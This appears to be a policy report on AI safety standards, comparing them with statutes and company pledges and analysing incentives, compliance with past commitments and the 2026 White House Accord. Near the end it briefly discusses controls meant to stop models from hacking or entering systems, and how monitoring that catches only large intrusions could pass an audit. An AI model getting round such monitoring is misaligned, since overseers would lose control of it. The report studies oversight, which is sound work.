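# Safety standards as a tool of AI governance: how they set targets, create incentives and draw on expert practice

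## What is a safety standard, and how does it differ from a law or a pledge?

A safety standard is a written, agreed specification of what counts as safe enough, with enough detail that someone can judge whether a product or an organisation complies. Food inspectors, aircraft makers and nuclear engineers have long worked with such standards. Those for artificial intelligence are newer and less developed, and some researchers, companies and governments now want more of them to govern the most capable systems. They argue that a company behaves more safely when it knows exactly what it must do and has a reason to do it, and that general laws and public promises often provide neither. Judging that argument requires a clear definition, because people use the word "standard" for several different things.

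A limit on contaminants in food is a familiar example of a safety standard. Rice plants take up cadmium, a toxic metal, from the soil. Toxicologists estimate how much cadmium a person can eat over many years without appreciable harm. A committee uses that estimate to set a maximum weight of cadmium per kilogram of rice, and names a laboratory method for measuring it. The miller then has a target, and a buyer can have a sample tested to check whether the miller has met it. The limit reflects how much risk a group of experts agreed to accept, so rice that meets it is not necessarily harmless.

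### A broad sense and a narrow one

In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage uses "standard" broadly to mean a detailed and mutually agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough" for the most capable AI systems, which experts revise over time. Under this definition, it doesn't matter who issues the standard. He treats standards as one of three things AI governance needs, along with incentives and evidence.

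Standards professionals use the term more narrowly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write standards through committees of national members, define a standard as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use" (definition published by Croatia's standards institute, HZN). A standards body writes and revises standards by a set procedure, which gives them much of their authority. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2016), whose Circular A-119 governs how federal agencies use standards, expects five things of a body that claims to work by voluntary consensus: openness to interested parties, a balance in which no single interest dominates, due process, a route of appeal, and consensus. OMB defines consensus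 as general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity. Under the ISO/IEC procedural rules, consensus also requires the resolution of substantial objections. Many useful documents come from organisations that work differently. *International standards and "private standards"* (ISO, 2010) grants that some of these may be perfectly valid for their purpose, but holds that they lack the disciplines of a formal international standard.

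A standard in the broad sense may not be one in the narrow sense, and vice versa. Experts may agree on what careful work looks like but find it too hard to describe in the exact language of a formal document. Brundage counts the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice among the important standards efforts, along with the best practices of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI companies, although neither is the work of ISO or a similar organisation. A committee can also publish a formal standard that sits behind a paywall and that few people read, which Brundage thinks is common today. The paywalls exist because most standards organisations, as Kerry (2024) points out in *Small Yards, Big Tents*, depend on income from membership fees and from licences to their documents.

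A formal standard also need not set a level of safety. OMB's definition covers terminology, symbols, packaging, test methods and data formats, so a committee can issue a sound AI standard that defines vocabulary without specifying how much risk is acceptable. In early 2024 Kerry counted 17 standards and reports from the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, with 27 more in progress. It is unclear from those totals how many of the documents specify when a developer should hold back a model. The broad sense of "standard" is therefore more useful for judging AI policy, provided its demand for detail is kept. This report uses "formal standard" for the narrow sense.

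### Practices, promises and checks

A best practice is a method that experts recommend but no body has yet made a standard. A pledge is a company's public promise about its own conduct, and breaking it carries no legal penalty in itself. In December 2026, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten core principles for responsible development. Such principles can state a general aim, but they amount to a standard only if an outsider could examine a company and give a yes-or-no answer on whether it meets a given principle.

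Several of those signatories are frontier developers, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Frontier developers commonly publish a safety framework, a company policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities its models reach. If tests show that a model could give real help to someone planning a cyberattack, for example, the framework might commit the company to tighter security or a restricted release. Because the company writes the framework, it can also rewrite it unless a law intervenes, as one now does in California. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires each "large frontier developer" to write, implement and publish a framework. According to MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, the law defines frontier models by a threshold of computing power and large developers by a further threshold of $500 million in revenue. The framework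 must address catastrophic risks, which the statute defines as those that could kill more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

Checking has a vocabulary of its own, and ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) is the reference for it. An audit is a process of obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively, to determine how far it meets requirements that someone specified beforehand. Without prior requirements there is nothing to audit against, which is one reason why people who want AI audits also tend to want AI standards. ISO/IEC then sort checks by who performs them:

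- A miller who tests the mill's own rice performs a first-party check, and the statement that follows is a declaration.
- A supermarket that inspects its supplier is a second party, because it has a user's interest in the rice.
- An inspection company that is independent of the miller and has no such interest is a third party, and its statement that the rice meets the limit is a certification.

Accreditation means that an authoritative body, usually a national one, has attested that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. ISO issues no certificates, despite the common phrase "ISO-certified", and certifiers can choose whether to seek accreditation, as ISO's *How to become a certification body* explains.

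In debates about AI, "audit" usually means an examination by an outsider. The ISO/IEC rules are stricter about who counts as one. A consultant who acts on a company's behalf and under its control is still performing a first-party check, so a developer that hires respected testers and directs their work is checking itself. ISO/IEC also caution that a statement of conformity offers assurance but is not by itself a legal guarantee.

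### One requirement in three forms

Standards also differ in what they prescribe. For example, a standard might include the requirement "test the model for dangerous cyber capability", meaning the ability to break into computer systems or help someone else do so.

A design standard would prescribe the test itself. Before release, the developer would have to run the model on a named set of 200 intrusion exercises and file the scores. The model would get ten attempts at each exercise, with its safeguards switched off, in a network cut off from the internet. An auditor could check compliance with little more than the logs. But once models can solve all 200 exercises, or have been trained on the answers, a developer can comply and learn almost nothing from the test.

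A process standard would prescribe how the developer manages the risk. The developer would have to name a responsible officer, choose tests suited to the model and explain the choice, decide in advance which results would stop a release, and review the whole procedure at fixed intervals. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), study the legal version of this approach, which other scholars have called process-based or systems-based standards. Process standards cope well with change because the developer can replace outdated tests without waiting for a committee. Their weakness is that an auditor may find no fault with the procedure even though the model is dangerous.

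A performance standard would set a measurable result and let the developer choose how to reach it. For testing, the standard might require that an independent team with two weeks of full access finds no serious cyber capability that the developer's own tests missed. A bolder committee could set a limit on the model itself, such as that the released system succeeds in at most one in a hundred attempted intrusions against a reference network. Testing would then be the proof of compliance rather than the requirement. OMB instructs US agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible and appropriate, because they give companies the most freedom in how they reach the result. The difficulty is that "serious cyber capability" needs a unit and a test method, like those for cadmium, before anyone can defend a numerical limit.

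Documents often mix these forms, and the labels are unreliable. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* notes that some professionals say "performance-based" when they mean a duty to run a safety management programme, which is a process requirement. Readers can test a claim that an AI standard is performance-based by checking whether it requires a measurable result.

### From research finding to binding rule

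Most standards begin as a way of working that someone has already adopted. Suppose researchers find that a model does far better at intrusion exercises when it has software tools and many attempts, so tests without them understate the danger. One developer adds both to its own tests. Other companies copy the method as staff change jobs and researchers compare notes, and it becomes common practice in the industry, though nobody has written it down for outsiders.

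Published guidance comes next, in which an industry association or public institute sets out which tools to supply and how many attempts to allow. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has taken up this work. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the institute committed to helping establish best practice "that could later inform formal technical standards", and said it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

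A standards body may then take up the guidance, circulate drafts, deal with objections and issue a formal standard. The ISO/IEC definition includes a note that standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. Consolidation takes time, so a field whose methods change every few months will tend to have a lot of guidance and few formal standards.

The last step is reference, in which a regulator or a buyer writes the standard into a rule or a contract, in whole, in part or by citing it. US law requires agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in place of the government's own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base their product regulations on relevant international standards where these exist. A committee's text can thus become part of the law in many countries even though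 no legislature drafted it. But a rule that cites one edition of a standard does not change when the committee issues the next, so OMB requires agencies to review such rules to keep the references current.

The order of these steps can vary. The EU's AI Act created the legal duty first and called for a code of practice to supply the detail later. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a federal law under which agencies could start formal standard-setting, draw on the best practices that emerge from companies' own commitments, and require companies to meet the resulting standards.

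### Statute, standard and pledge compared

| | Statute | Standard | Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | A legislature; agencies often add rules under it | A standards body's committee or another expert group, often with many industry members | The company, alone or with other companies and governments |
| How specific it is | Often a general duty, sometimes with thresholds | Detailed enough for someone to judge compliance | Usually general; the company chooses |
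| How fast it changes | Slowly, since amendment needs a new vote | At the pace of the body's revision procedure | As fast as the company likes, in either direction |
| Who checks | A regulator, a public prosecutor or a court | The company, a customer, or an independent auditor or certifier | Nobody by right; outsiders depend on the access the company grants |
| What follows a breach | Fines, court orders or liability | Loss of a certificate or a customer; legal penalties only if a law or contract cites the standard | Embarrassment and lost trust |

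Statutes are often deliberately general. The National Academies give the example of American employers, who must keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. The version of New York's RAISE Act that Americans for Responsible Innovation described in 2025 was similar, requiring developers to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. A company can learn from either rule which outcome the legislature wants to prevent, but very little about which tests to run. Statutes do, however, give someone the power to enforce them. Under an earlier text of SB 53, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis, the state's Attorney General would enforce the law through civil penalties, though the amount was still blank.

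The main weakness of pledges is that it is hard to check whether companies keep them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers to access models and independently verify safety claims among the gaps in British policy. Without access to a model, outsiders have little evidence against which to check a company's account of its own tests.

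### How the three combine

A formal standard is not binding by itself. EU law defines a standard as a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". World Trade Organization rules use a separate term, technical regulation, for a document that sets mandatory product characteristics or production methods. The same text can therefore be voluntary in one country and mandatory in another, depending on the legal instrument that cites it. EU law also allows an intermediate arrangement, in which a company that meets certain named standards is presumed to comply with the law.

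SB 53 ties the law to standards more loosely. According to its summary, a large developer must describe how it "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices into its framework. Brookings and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* both describe this as a duty to show or document alignment with standards, which sounds firmer than the summary's wording. On the looser reading, a developer must explain how it uses standards but need not meet any particular one. The duty to implement the framework is more demanding, because it lets the state enforce a policy that the company wrote for itself.

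Other governments are trying to combine standards and law more closely. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, while the US federal government has largely favoured voluntary safeguards. In November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate mandatory protections called "AI Standards", with a new regulator and "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) cautions that there is no draft bill yet and no threshold for which companies it would cover. Despite the name, these would be statutory duties, and someone would still have to specify what counts as an adequate security control.

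Companies can also pledge to follow a standard. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, joined six governments in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security, agreeing to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that nobody had explained how the commitments would be enforced. Much of what the companies promised also depends on standards that they or others have yet to write.

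## How could a standard make an AI company safer?

The case for AI safety standards is a prediction about how companies will behave, and few advocates expect a written text to change that behaviour alone. Brundage, who pairs standards with incentives and evidence, adds that even this combination leaves gaps, since society also needs technical solutions to safety problems and a way of knowing who the leading developers are. Peter Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, had already made a general case for standards as a way to spread careful practice and build trust between competing laboratories. With contributions from other advocates, the argument runs in six steps:

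1. Experts agree on a written standard. Brundage wants precision where companies need predictability, and flexibility elsewhere.
2. Managers treat the text as a target, and staff who want more caution can appeal to it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, described a similar effect of companies' own commitments in Cold Takes' *What AI companies can do today to help*, an essay of 2023.
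3. Governments, customers, insurers or investors reward companies that meet the standard or penalise those that miss it. These are the incentives in Brundage's scheme.
4. Outsiders obtain evidence of compliance from published information, independent assessments and whistleblowers. Rewards then go to companies that have earned them, and competitors have less reason to suspect one another.
5. Because competitors carry the same costs, caution becomes less of a commercial handicap. Careful practices spread, and legislators can eventually require them. O’Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe this route into law in an Effective Altruism Forum post on standards for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change society profoundly.
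6. The work that the standard requires lowers the risk of serious harm.

### Inside the company

A manager can budget for a specific requirement more easily than for "reasonable care over cyber risk". If a standard requires an independent team to have two weeks of full access to a model before release, she can hire the team, reserve the computing time and set the launch date accordingly. She can also tell her superiors when the work is finished, which is hard if the only requirement is to take reasonable care.

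A written method also takes less work to adopt. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a company with a standard to follow needs less trial and error to reach the same result. Specialists can learn the standard once and use it at several employers. This matters most for companies that enter the field late or have small safety teams, because they can copy a method that would have taken them months to work out.

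Large safety measures usually depend on people who don't work on safety. Filters that stop a model from helping with biological weapons, for example, need researchers to design them, engineers to run them in every product, and sales staff to deal with customers whose harmless questions are blocked. Each group has other priorities, and a target that the whole company has accepted makes it harder for any of them to put the work off. Anthropic runs such filters under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as part of its protections against chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Karnofsky has stressed how much effort those protections took. This is one company's experience with its own policy, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have built without it.

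The same policy also shows what can happen when a target is too demanding. Earlier versions required very costly safeguards at higher levels of capability, or a pause in development if the safeguards weren't ready. Williams and Freund explain that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached the next level, and the company cited the problem when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Karnofsky thought the highest level on a security scale devised by RAND, a research institute, was not currently achievable. If a committee sets a target nobody can reach, companies may therefore report less honestly without improving their safeguards.

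A standard can also strengthen the position of employees who want to slow a release down. Suppose a safety researcher thinks a system needs more testing before launch and the head of product disagrees. If a written standard requires a test that hasn't been run, the researcher can name that test and ask who will approve skipping it, rather than only offering a competing opinion before a deadline. Karnofsky argues in his Cold Takes essay that people at a company who would like to deploy an unsafe system may find it hard to do so once the company has promised not to. He grants that showing a system to be safe involves a lot of judgement, but thinks that agreeing in advance that certain evidence is not good enough "could go a long way".

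Karnofsky was writing about promises that companies make for themselves and can withdraw, and he disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic. In the discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3* on the web forum LessWrong, one critic objected that if Anthropic could change its commitment to pause at any time, it had never committed to pausing. An employee who cites a standard controlled by an outside body is in a stronger position, because managers who want to launch cannot amend it first.

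Cihon expects a slower effect on habits. He suggests a standard under which researchers would complete a checklist before starting a project. They would record exactly what the system should do, how they have made it robust, and how they will check that it behaves as intended. Developers could build the checklist into the software, so that researchers have to consider the risks before they can train a model. Cihon hopes that repetition will make the procedure routine, and that this will encourage a culture of responsibility. But researchers might also learn to click through the list without thinking.

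### Buyers, rivals and legislators

A shared standard makes it easier for people outside a company to compare its models with others. Suppose a hospital is choosing between three AI models, and each developer has published a long safety report. One developer describes forty tests, another describes twelve harder ones, and the third explains its general philosophy. The hospital can't tell from these reports which model is safest. If all three developers had to report the same test under the same conditions, the hospital or a journalist could compare the results.

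Brundage imagines private scorecards that would rate AI the way consumer magazines rate household goods. O'Keefe and colleagues think an established standard can serve as a "floor" against which outsiders judge developers, especially those that helped write it. Karnofsky adds that new companies might feel soft pressure to make the same commitments as established ones, since refusing could put off potential employees and investors. These effects all depend on how much the audience cares about safety, and a buyer who mainly wants speed or a low price may ignore a scorecard.

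Competitors also have reasons to want the comparison. Anthropic justified its new policy in 2026 mainly by pointing to a collective action problem. According to Williams and Freund, the company argued that if it slowed down to put safeguards in place while others pressed ahead, less responsible developers could take the lead. It therefore dropped its commitment to pause, and it turned some of its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Brundage thinks suspicion between competitors is already driving some of them to cut corners. A company that believes its rivals are skipping tests has a motive to skip its own, even if the belief is wrong.

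Standards could reduce that suspicion. Cihon argues that when a laboratory publicly and credibly commits to a specific standard, others learn something about how the laboratory works while its technical secrets stay private. Setting standards is also a less legally risky way for companies to work together on safety. Competitors who agree among themselves to delay products risk breaking competition law, but O'Keefe and colleagues note that US law gives special protection to genuine standard-setting.

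Legislators seldom know which tests a frontier model should pass, and they can use a standard instead of deciding for themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect standards bodies to revise their documents faster than governments revise regulations, though still slowly.

AI companies' safety frameworks have already followed part of this route. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the evaluation group METR promoted such policies as a first step that companies could take themselves, but said it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Anthropic published the first one that September. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which Williams and Freund describe as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The precedent is only partial, because SB 53 largely lets developers choose their own safeguards.

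### A game with two companies

An invented example shows how a standard could change companies' incentives. Two companies, Alder and Birch, are each about to release a model. Each can run full safety tests, which delay the launch, or skip them. Each company's payoff, in arbitrary units, includes everything it cares about, such as profit, reputation and its share of the damage if an accident turns the public against the industry.

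| | Birch is cautious | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| Alder is cautious | Alder 50, Birch 50 | Alder 35, Birch 60 |
| Alder skips | Alder 60, Birch 35 | Alder 40, Birch 40 |

If Birch tests, Alder gets 60 by skipping and 50 by testing. If Birch skips, Alder gets 40 by skipping and 35 by testing. Skipping is therefore better for each company whatever the other does. Both skip and get 40, although both would have got 50 if they had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Cihon uses the same model for standards that limit harm to others, such as pollution standards. A business that ignores a pollution standard saves money while other people bear most of the damage.

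Now suppose a company that skips the tests has a probability *p* of being caught and paying a penalty *F*. Skipping costs it *pF* on average. Skipping also gains it 10 when its rival is cautious and 5 when its rival skips, so once *pF* exceeds 10, caution is better whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 100, for example, the chance of detection has to be above 10%.

A smaller penalty can stop only one of the two companies from skipping tests. If *pF* is 7, a company still gains by skipping when its rival tests, since it gets 53 instead of 50. But it loses by skipping when its rival also skips, since it gets 33 instead of 35. The stable outcome is for one company to test while the other skips, which leaves the company that tests with 35, the lowest payoff in the original table.

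A written standard helps here mainly by raising *p*. To penalise Alder, an inspector has to find out which tests it ran and then show that they fell short. Suppose she finds out 40% of the time. Without a written requirement, Alder can argue that its tests were reasonable, and she might prove otherwise one time in twenty. Then *p* is 0.02, and the penalty would have to exceed 500, over eight times the largest payoff in the table. If a standard lists the required tests and she wins nine times in ten, *p* rises to 0.36 and a penalty of 28 is enough. If nobody can say what counts as skipping tests, *p* is close to zero and no realistic penalty would deter Alder.

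Vague rules can also lead inspectors to wrongly penalise companies that do test. If this happens with probability *q*, a cautious company pays *qF* in fines on average, and (*p* − *q*)*F* must exceed 10 to make caution the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors cannot tell cautious companies from careless ones, *p* equals *q* and raising the fine does not help.

A standard can sometimes work without any penalty. Suppose a company that skips alone gets 48 instead of the 60 in the original table, perhaps because some customers leave or some of its researchers resign. Alder then does better by testing if Birch tests (50 against 48) and by skipping if Birch skips (40 against 35). The game now has two stable outcomes, or equilibria, in which both companies test or both skip. Both companies prefer the first, but they can get stuck in the second because neither wants to be the only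 one that tests.

If Alder thinks Birch will test with probability *x*, it can expect 35 + 15*x* from testing and 40 + 8*x* from skipping. Testing is better when *x* is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. If Alder thinks Birch is as likely to skip as to test, Alder will skip, even though it would prefer that both test. A standard that both companies have publicly adopted could raise their confidence above 71%, as long as each believes the other intends to follow it.

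Cihon similarly distinguishes standards that companies have their own reasons to follow from standards they can gain by breaking. Companies readily follow a standard for telephone connections, because a phone that can't call other phones is of little use. They may need an institution to help them agree on the standard, but nobody has to enforce it. When companies can gain by breaking a standard, they also need institutions to enforce it.

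It is hard to tell which version of the game is closer to the AI industry. Anthropic says that some safeguards make sense only if competitors match them, which fits the second version, where a company tests if it expects its rival to test. But a company in the first version would also have strong reason to say this publicly and then skip testing.

Karnofsky doubts that either version describes the industry well. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of their interview, he strongly rejects the view that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone wishes they could slow down. Suppose Birch trails the leaders, sees a fast race as its chance to overtake them, and gets 55 when both companies skip testing. It would be 5 worse off if both tested, so it would have reason to oppose the standard from the start, even if its rivals promised to test too.

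### Which steps are certain?

Parts of the argument follow from logic. An audit needs a requirement to check against, however companies behave. A company that cares only about its payoff will meet a requirement when the expected penalty for skipping it is larger than the gain.

The remaining steps rest on empirical assumptions that may not hold: that experts know enough to write a useful standard, that the actual penalties and rewards are large enough to outweigh the gains from being first to market, and that outsiders can get evidence a company hasn't tailored for them. Inside the company, managers may treat the standard as paperwork, and a researcher who cites it at a launch meeting may still be overruled.

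The most important assumption is that the required work makes accidents less likely. The 50 that each cautious company receives in the table depends on this. If the tests missed the behaviour that later caused an accident, both companies could comply fully and accept the delay without being any safer. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a standards body for advanced AI should state how far each standard, properly applied, reduces the worst risks. That would make the assumption explicit and discourage buyers from treating a certificate as proof of safety.

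A standard can do some good even if some of the assumptions behind it turn out to be wrong. A company that already wants to be careful can use a clear target even if no regulator enforces it, and a small developer can copy a good method without knowing what its competitors do. The benefits that depend on competition are more fragile, because a company has no reason to feel reassured by a competitor's adoption of a standard if nobody can check whether the competitor follows it.

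### Research that customers never see

Cihon identified a limit to market incentives, which reward compliance only when it affects something a customer buys or asks about. A shipping company soon notices if a container is the wrong size. A business that buys access to an AI model can test whether the model refuses dangerous requests, and it can ask for a certificate. But it is unlikely to learn whether the developer ran a risky experiment a year earlier on a model that was never sold.

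Cihon argued that the further an activity is from a sale, the harder it is to create an incentive without outside intervention. He concluded that a safety standard for basic AI research was unlikely to appear unless the AI community made a concerted effort to create one, and he knew of no precedent for standards that govern fundamental research. This gap is serious because an AI model can do harm before any customer uses it. Williams and Freund make this point when they welcome Anthropic's decision to include some internally deployed models in its new risk reports.

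Cihon replies that other pressures can supply the incentives that product markets do not. The research checklist could be a start. Later, laboratories that run high-risk projects might need certification from an independent body, which could monitor their use of large amounts of computing hardware in real time. He also suggests that advocates could reward responsible laboratories with better public opinion and easier access to talented researchers. Access to researchers may do more to improve conduct inside a laboratory because researchers, unlike most customers, hear from former colleagues how a laboratory is run.

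This answer makes it harder to argue for standards. If product markets don't reward careful research, governments, researchers or the laboratories themselves have to create the incentive, and a standards body can't assume that companies will adopt its standard to increase sales.

In a comment on the post by O'Keefe and colleagues, Cihon wrote that it is hard for standards to influence what he called "the vanguard", the organisations at the front of a field. Standards usually spread good practice from those organisations to everyone else. In AI, they also build the most capable systems. Cihon thought the difficulty could be overcome, but said that a standard that changed the leaders' behaviour would be an exception to the usual pattern.

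### When the target becomes a ceiling

A standard could even make the most careful companies less careful. Once a company has met the requirement, customers and regulators may give it no extra credit for doing more. The finance department can ask why the safety team wants more money when the product already complies. The researcher who won the argument over a missing test by citing the standard now finds her opponents citing it against her, because it doesn't require the next test she wants.

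How much this matters depends on which companies relax. For example, ten companies might be scored for care from 0 to 10, with two leading developers at 9 and the other eight at 3, for an average of 4.2. If a new standard requires a score of 6 and all ten companies settle at exactly that level, the average rises to 6. But if the two leaders build nearly all of the dangerous models, the care taken over those models falls from 9 to 6.

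Brundage responds by proposing more than one standard. He wants several sources of pressure behind some shared requirements, but he also wants standards to differ somewhat, so that society doesn't have to choose between setting a bare minimum and pushing for continuous improvement. For instance, a government might fine companies that fall below the minimum, while insurers charge lower premiums to those that meet a higher bar. The leaders in the example would then have a reason to stay at 9 if the discount exceeded the cost of the extra work.

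Competitors can also push one another to adopt better safeguards. Anthropic's new policy commits it to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and can match them at a comparable cost. Williams and Freund hope that other companies will copy this commitment. Their targets would then rise as the best current practice improved, although the cost condition excludes the expensive safeguards that companies are most likely to hesitate over.

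Beyond the specific requirements, O’Keefe and colleagues would give organisations a broader duty to make extensive good-faith efforts to find and fix safety problems. Organisations could not conclude that a system was safe merely because they had completed a checklist. A company that stopped looking for problems after passing the listed tests would be breaking the standard.

This duty answers the objection in principle, but it is much harder to enforce than a list of tests. An inspector can prove that a company skipped a named test. To prove that its efforts were not extensive enough, she has to win the same argument about reasonable care that made *p* so low in the game. A committee could reduce the problem by requiring companies to record the hazards they looked for, what they found and what they changed. An auditor could confirm that the record exists and that the company acted on it,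 but would still need expert judgement to decide whether the search was good enough.

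## Why not rely on pledges, or on laws alone?

A standard takes time to write, and many people have to agree on it. It is simpler for governments to ask companies to pledge to behave well, or to require it by law. The US federal government has mostly asked for pledges.

### The case for pledges

A pledge needs only the consent of the companies that make it, so companies can agree to one within two months, faster than most legislatures could pass a law on a new technology. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that President Biden and his vice-president summoned the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023. By July, those four companies and three others had agreed to eight commitments on testing, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined in September,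 and Apple followed in 2024.

Pledges can also apply to work that no law covers. As Cihon pointed out, customers put little pressure on companies over research they never see, but a company can still promise to do that research carefully. For example, the accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 applies to models in training as well as models on sale.

Voluntary measures also leave room to experiment. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, acknowledge that companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment, aim for something other than the lowest legal risk, and use one approach in countries with different laws. This freedom is most useful early on, when nobody is sure which safeguards work.

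Finally, pledges can be a step toward rules. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the fact sheet for the first round, promised that an executive order and bipartisan legislation would follow. The companies said they would keep their commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect. The executive order followed, and a later administration rescinded it, but nobody withdrew the commitments. Safety frameworks went further and shaped laws such as California's SB 53.

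### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

The 2023 commitments included no criteria for deciding whether a company had kept them, so Wang and colleagues had to write some. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. They then looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

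The two scorers agreed only about three-quarters of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording and to differences in how much detail companies published. For instance, a commitment to "protecting children" could mean blocking abusive images or watching how young children use a chatbot. If two researchers with the same rubric often disagree about whether a company has kept its word, a journalist or a customer has little chance of settling the question.

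The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment, and none met all three of its indicators. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.

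These scores measure what companies disclosed, so some companies may have done more than their scores suggest. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reason to keep some details of their security secret. Other scores are probably too generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that make no audio or images automatically passed the indicators on labelling such material.

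The study also can't show how much the pledge changed companies' behavior. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but a company would want to advertise that even without the pledge. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government, which doesn't attract customers.

Eight of the companies make models that produce audio or images, and they averaged 83.9% on the commitment to label AI-generated material, higher than the full group's average on any other commitment. Many of them follow Content Credentials, an industry coalition's technical specification for recording where an image or recording came from. This suggests that detailed specifications help companies keep their commitments, but it does not prove it. Six of the eight companies sit on the coalition's steering committee and may have adopted a method they already liked, and labelling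 a picture is probably easier than protecting model weights from a determined thief.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum also averaged higher, at 74% against 41% for the other companies. The forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments. But its six members at the time were among the largest and richest companies in the study, so the reports may explain little of the gap.

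### Seoul, and a promise withdrawn

The next large pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, included a promise that was easier to check. Companies that signed it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 each agreed to publish a safety framework. They also agreed to decide what level of risk was intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, and signatories have a fair record of doing so, though Anthropic's framework predates the pledge. The promise to hold back a model is much harder to check, because each company sets its own limit and runs most of the tests.

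Anthropic's commitment to pause, which it dropped in February 2026, was an unusually clear pledge. Its main reason for dropping the commitment, that less responsible developers could take the lead, is plausible, but it exposes a weakness in any pledge that a company makes alone. A company has most to lose from pausing when competitors are close behind, so that is when it is most tempted to withdraw the pledge. Anthropic at least changed its policy in public and explained why, so outsiders could criticise the decision. If an outside body had written the requirement, customers and regulators would have seen that Anthropic no longer met the standard.

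### The White House Accord, clause by clause

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for artificial intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord as a single page with four layers of controls and audits. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the clauses. CNA, citing a White House statement, reported that officials met the companies again on 3 December and set dates.

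| What the companies promised in September | What they agreed in December | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment (how far they act as intended) during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process for the controls by 31 December 2026; have "minimum internal standards" for them in place by 31 January 2027 | Whether the announcement appears. The clause names no test or limit for the controls themselves |
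| An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | Whether the team exists, but not whether it has enough staff or authority |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 | Whether the company has hired one, if it gives the name |
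| An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports | "Aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | Whether it met, though a company that misses the date can say it tried |

The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect: some of its promises are easier to check. By the end of January 2027, a reporter could ask each company whether it had formed a team and hired an auditor, and expect a yes or a no. The 2023 promise of "empowering trust and safety teams" was too vague to check this way.

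However, the checkable parts mostly cover who does the work and specify little about how good the work must be. The auditor checks whether a company's controls operate as intended, but the Accord lets the company decide what they are intended to do. If a company intends its monitoring to catch only large intrusions by its models, an auditor could confirm that the monitoring works as intended while small intrusions continue.

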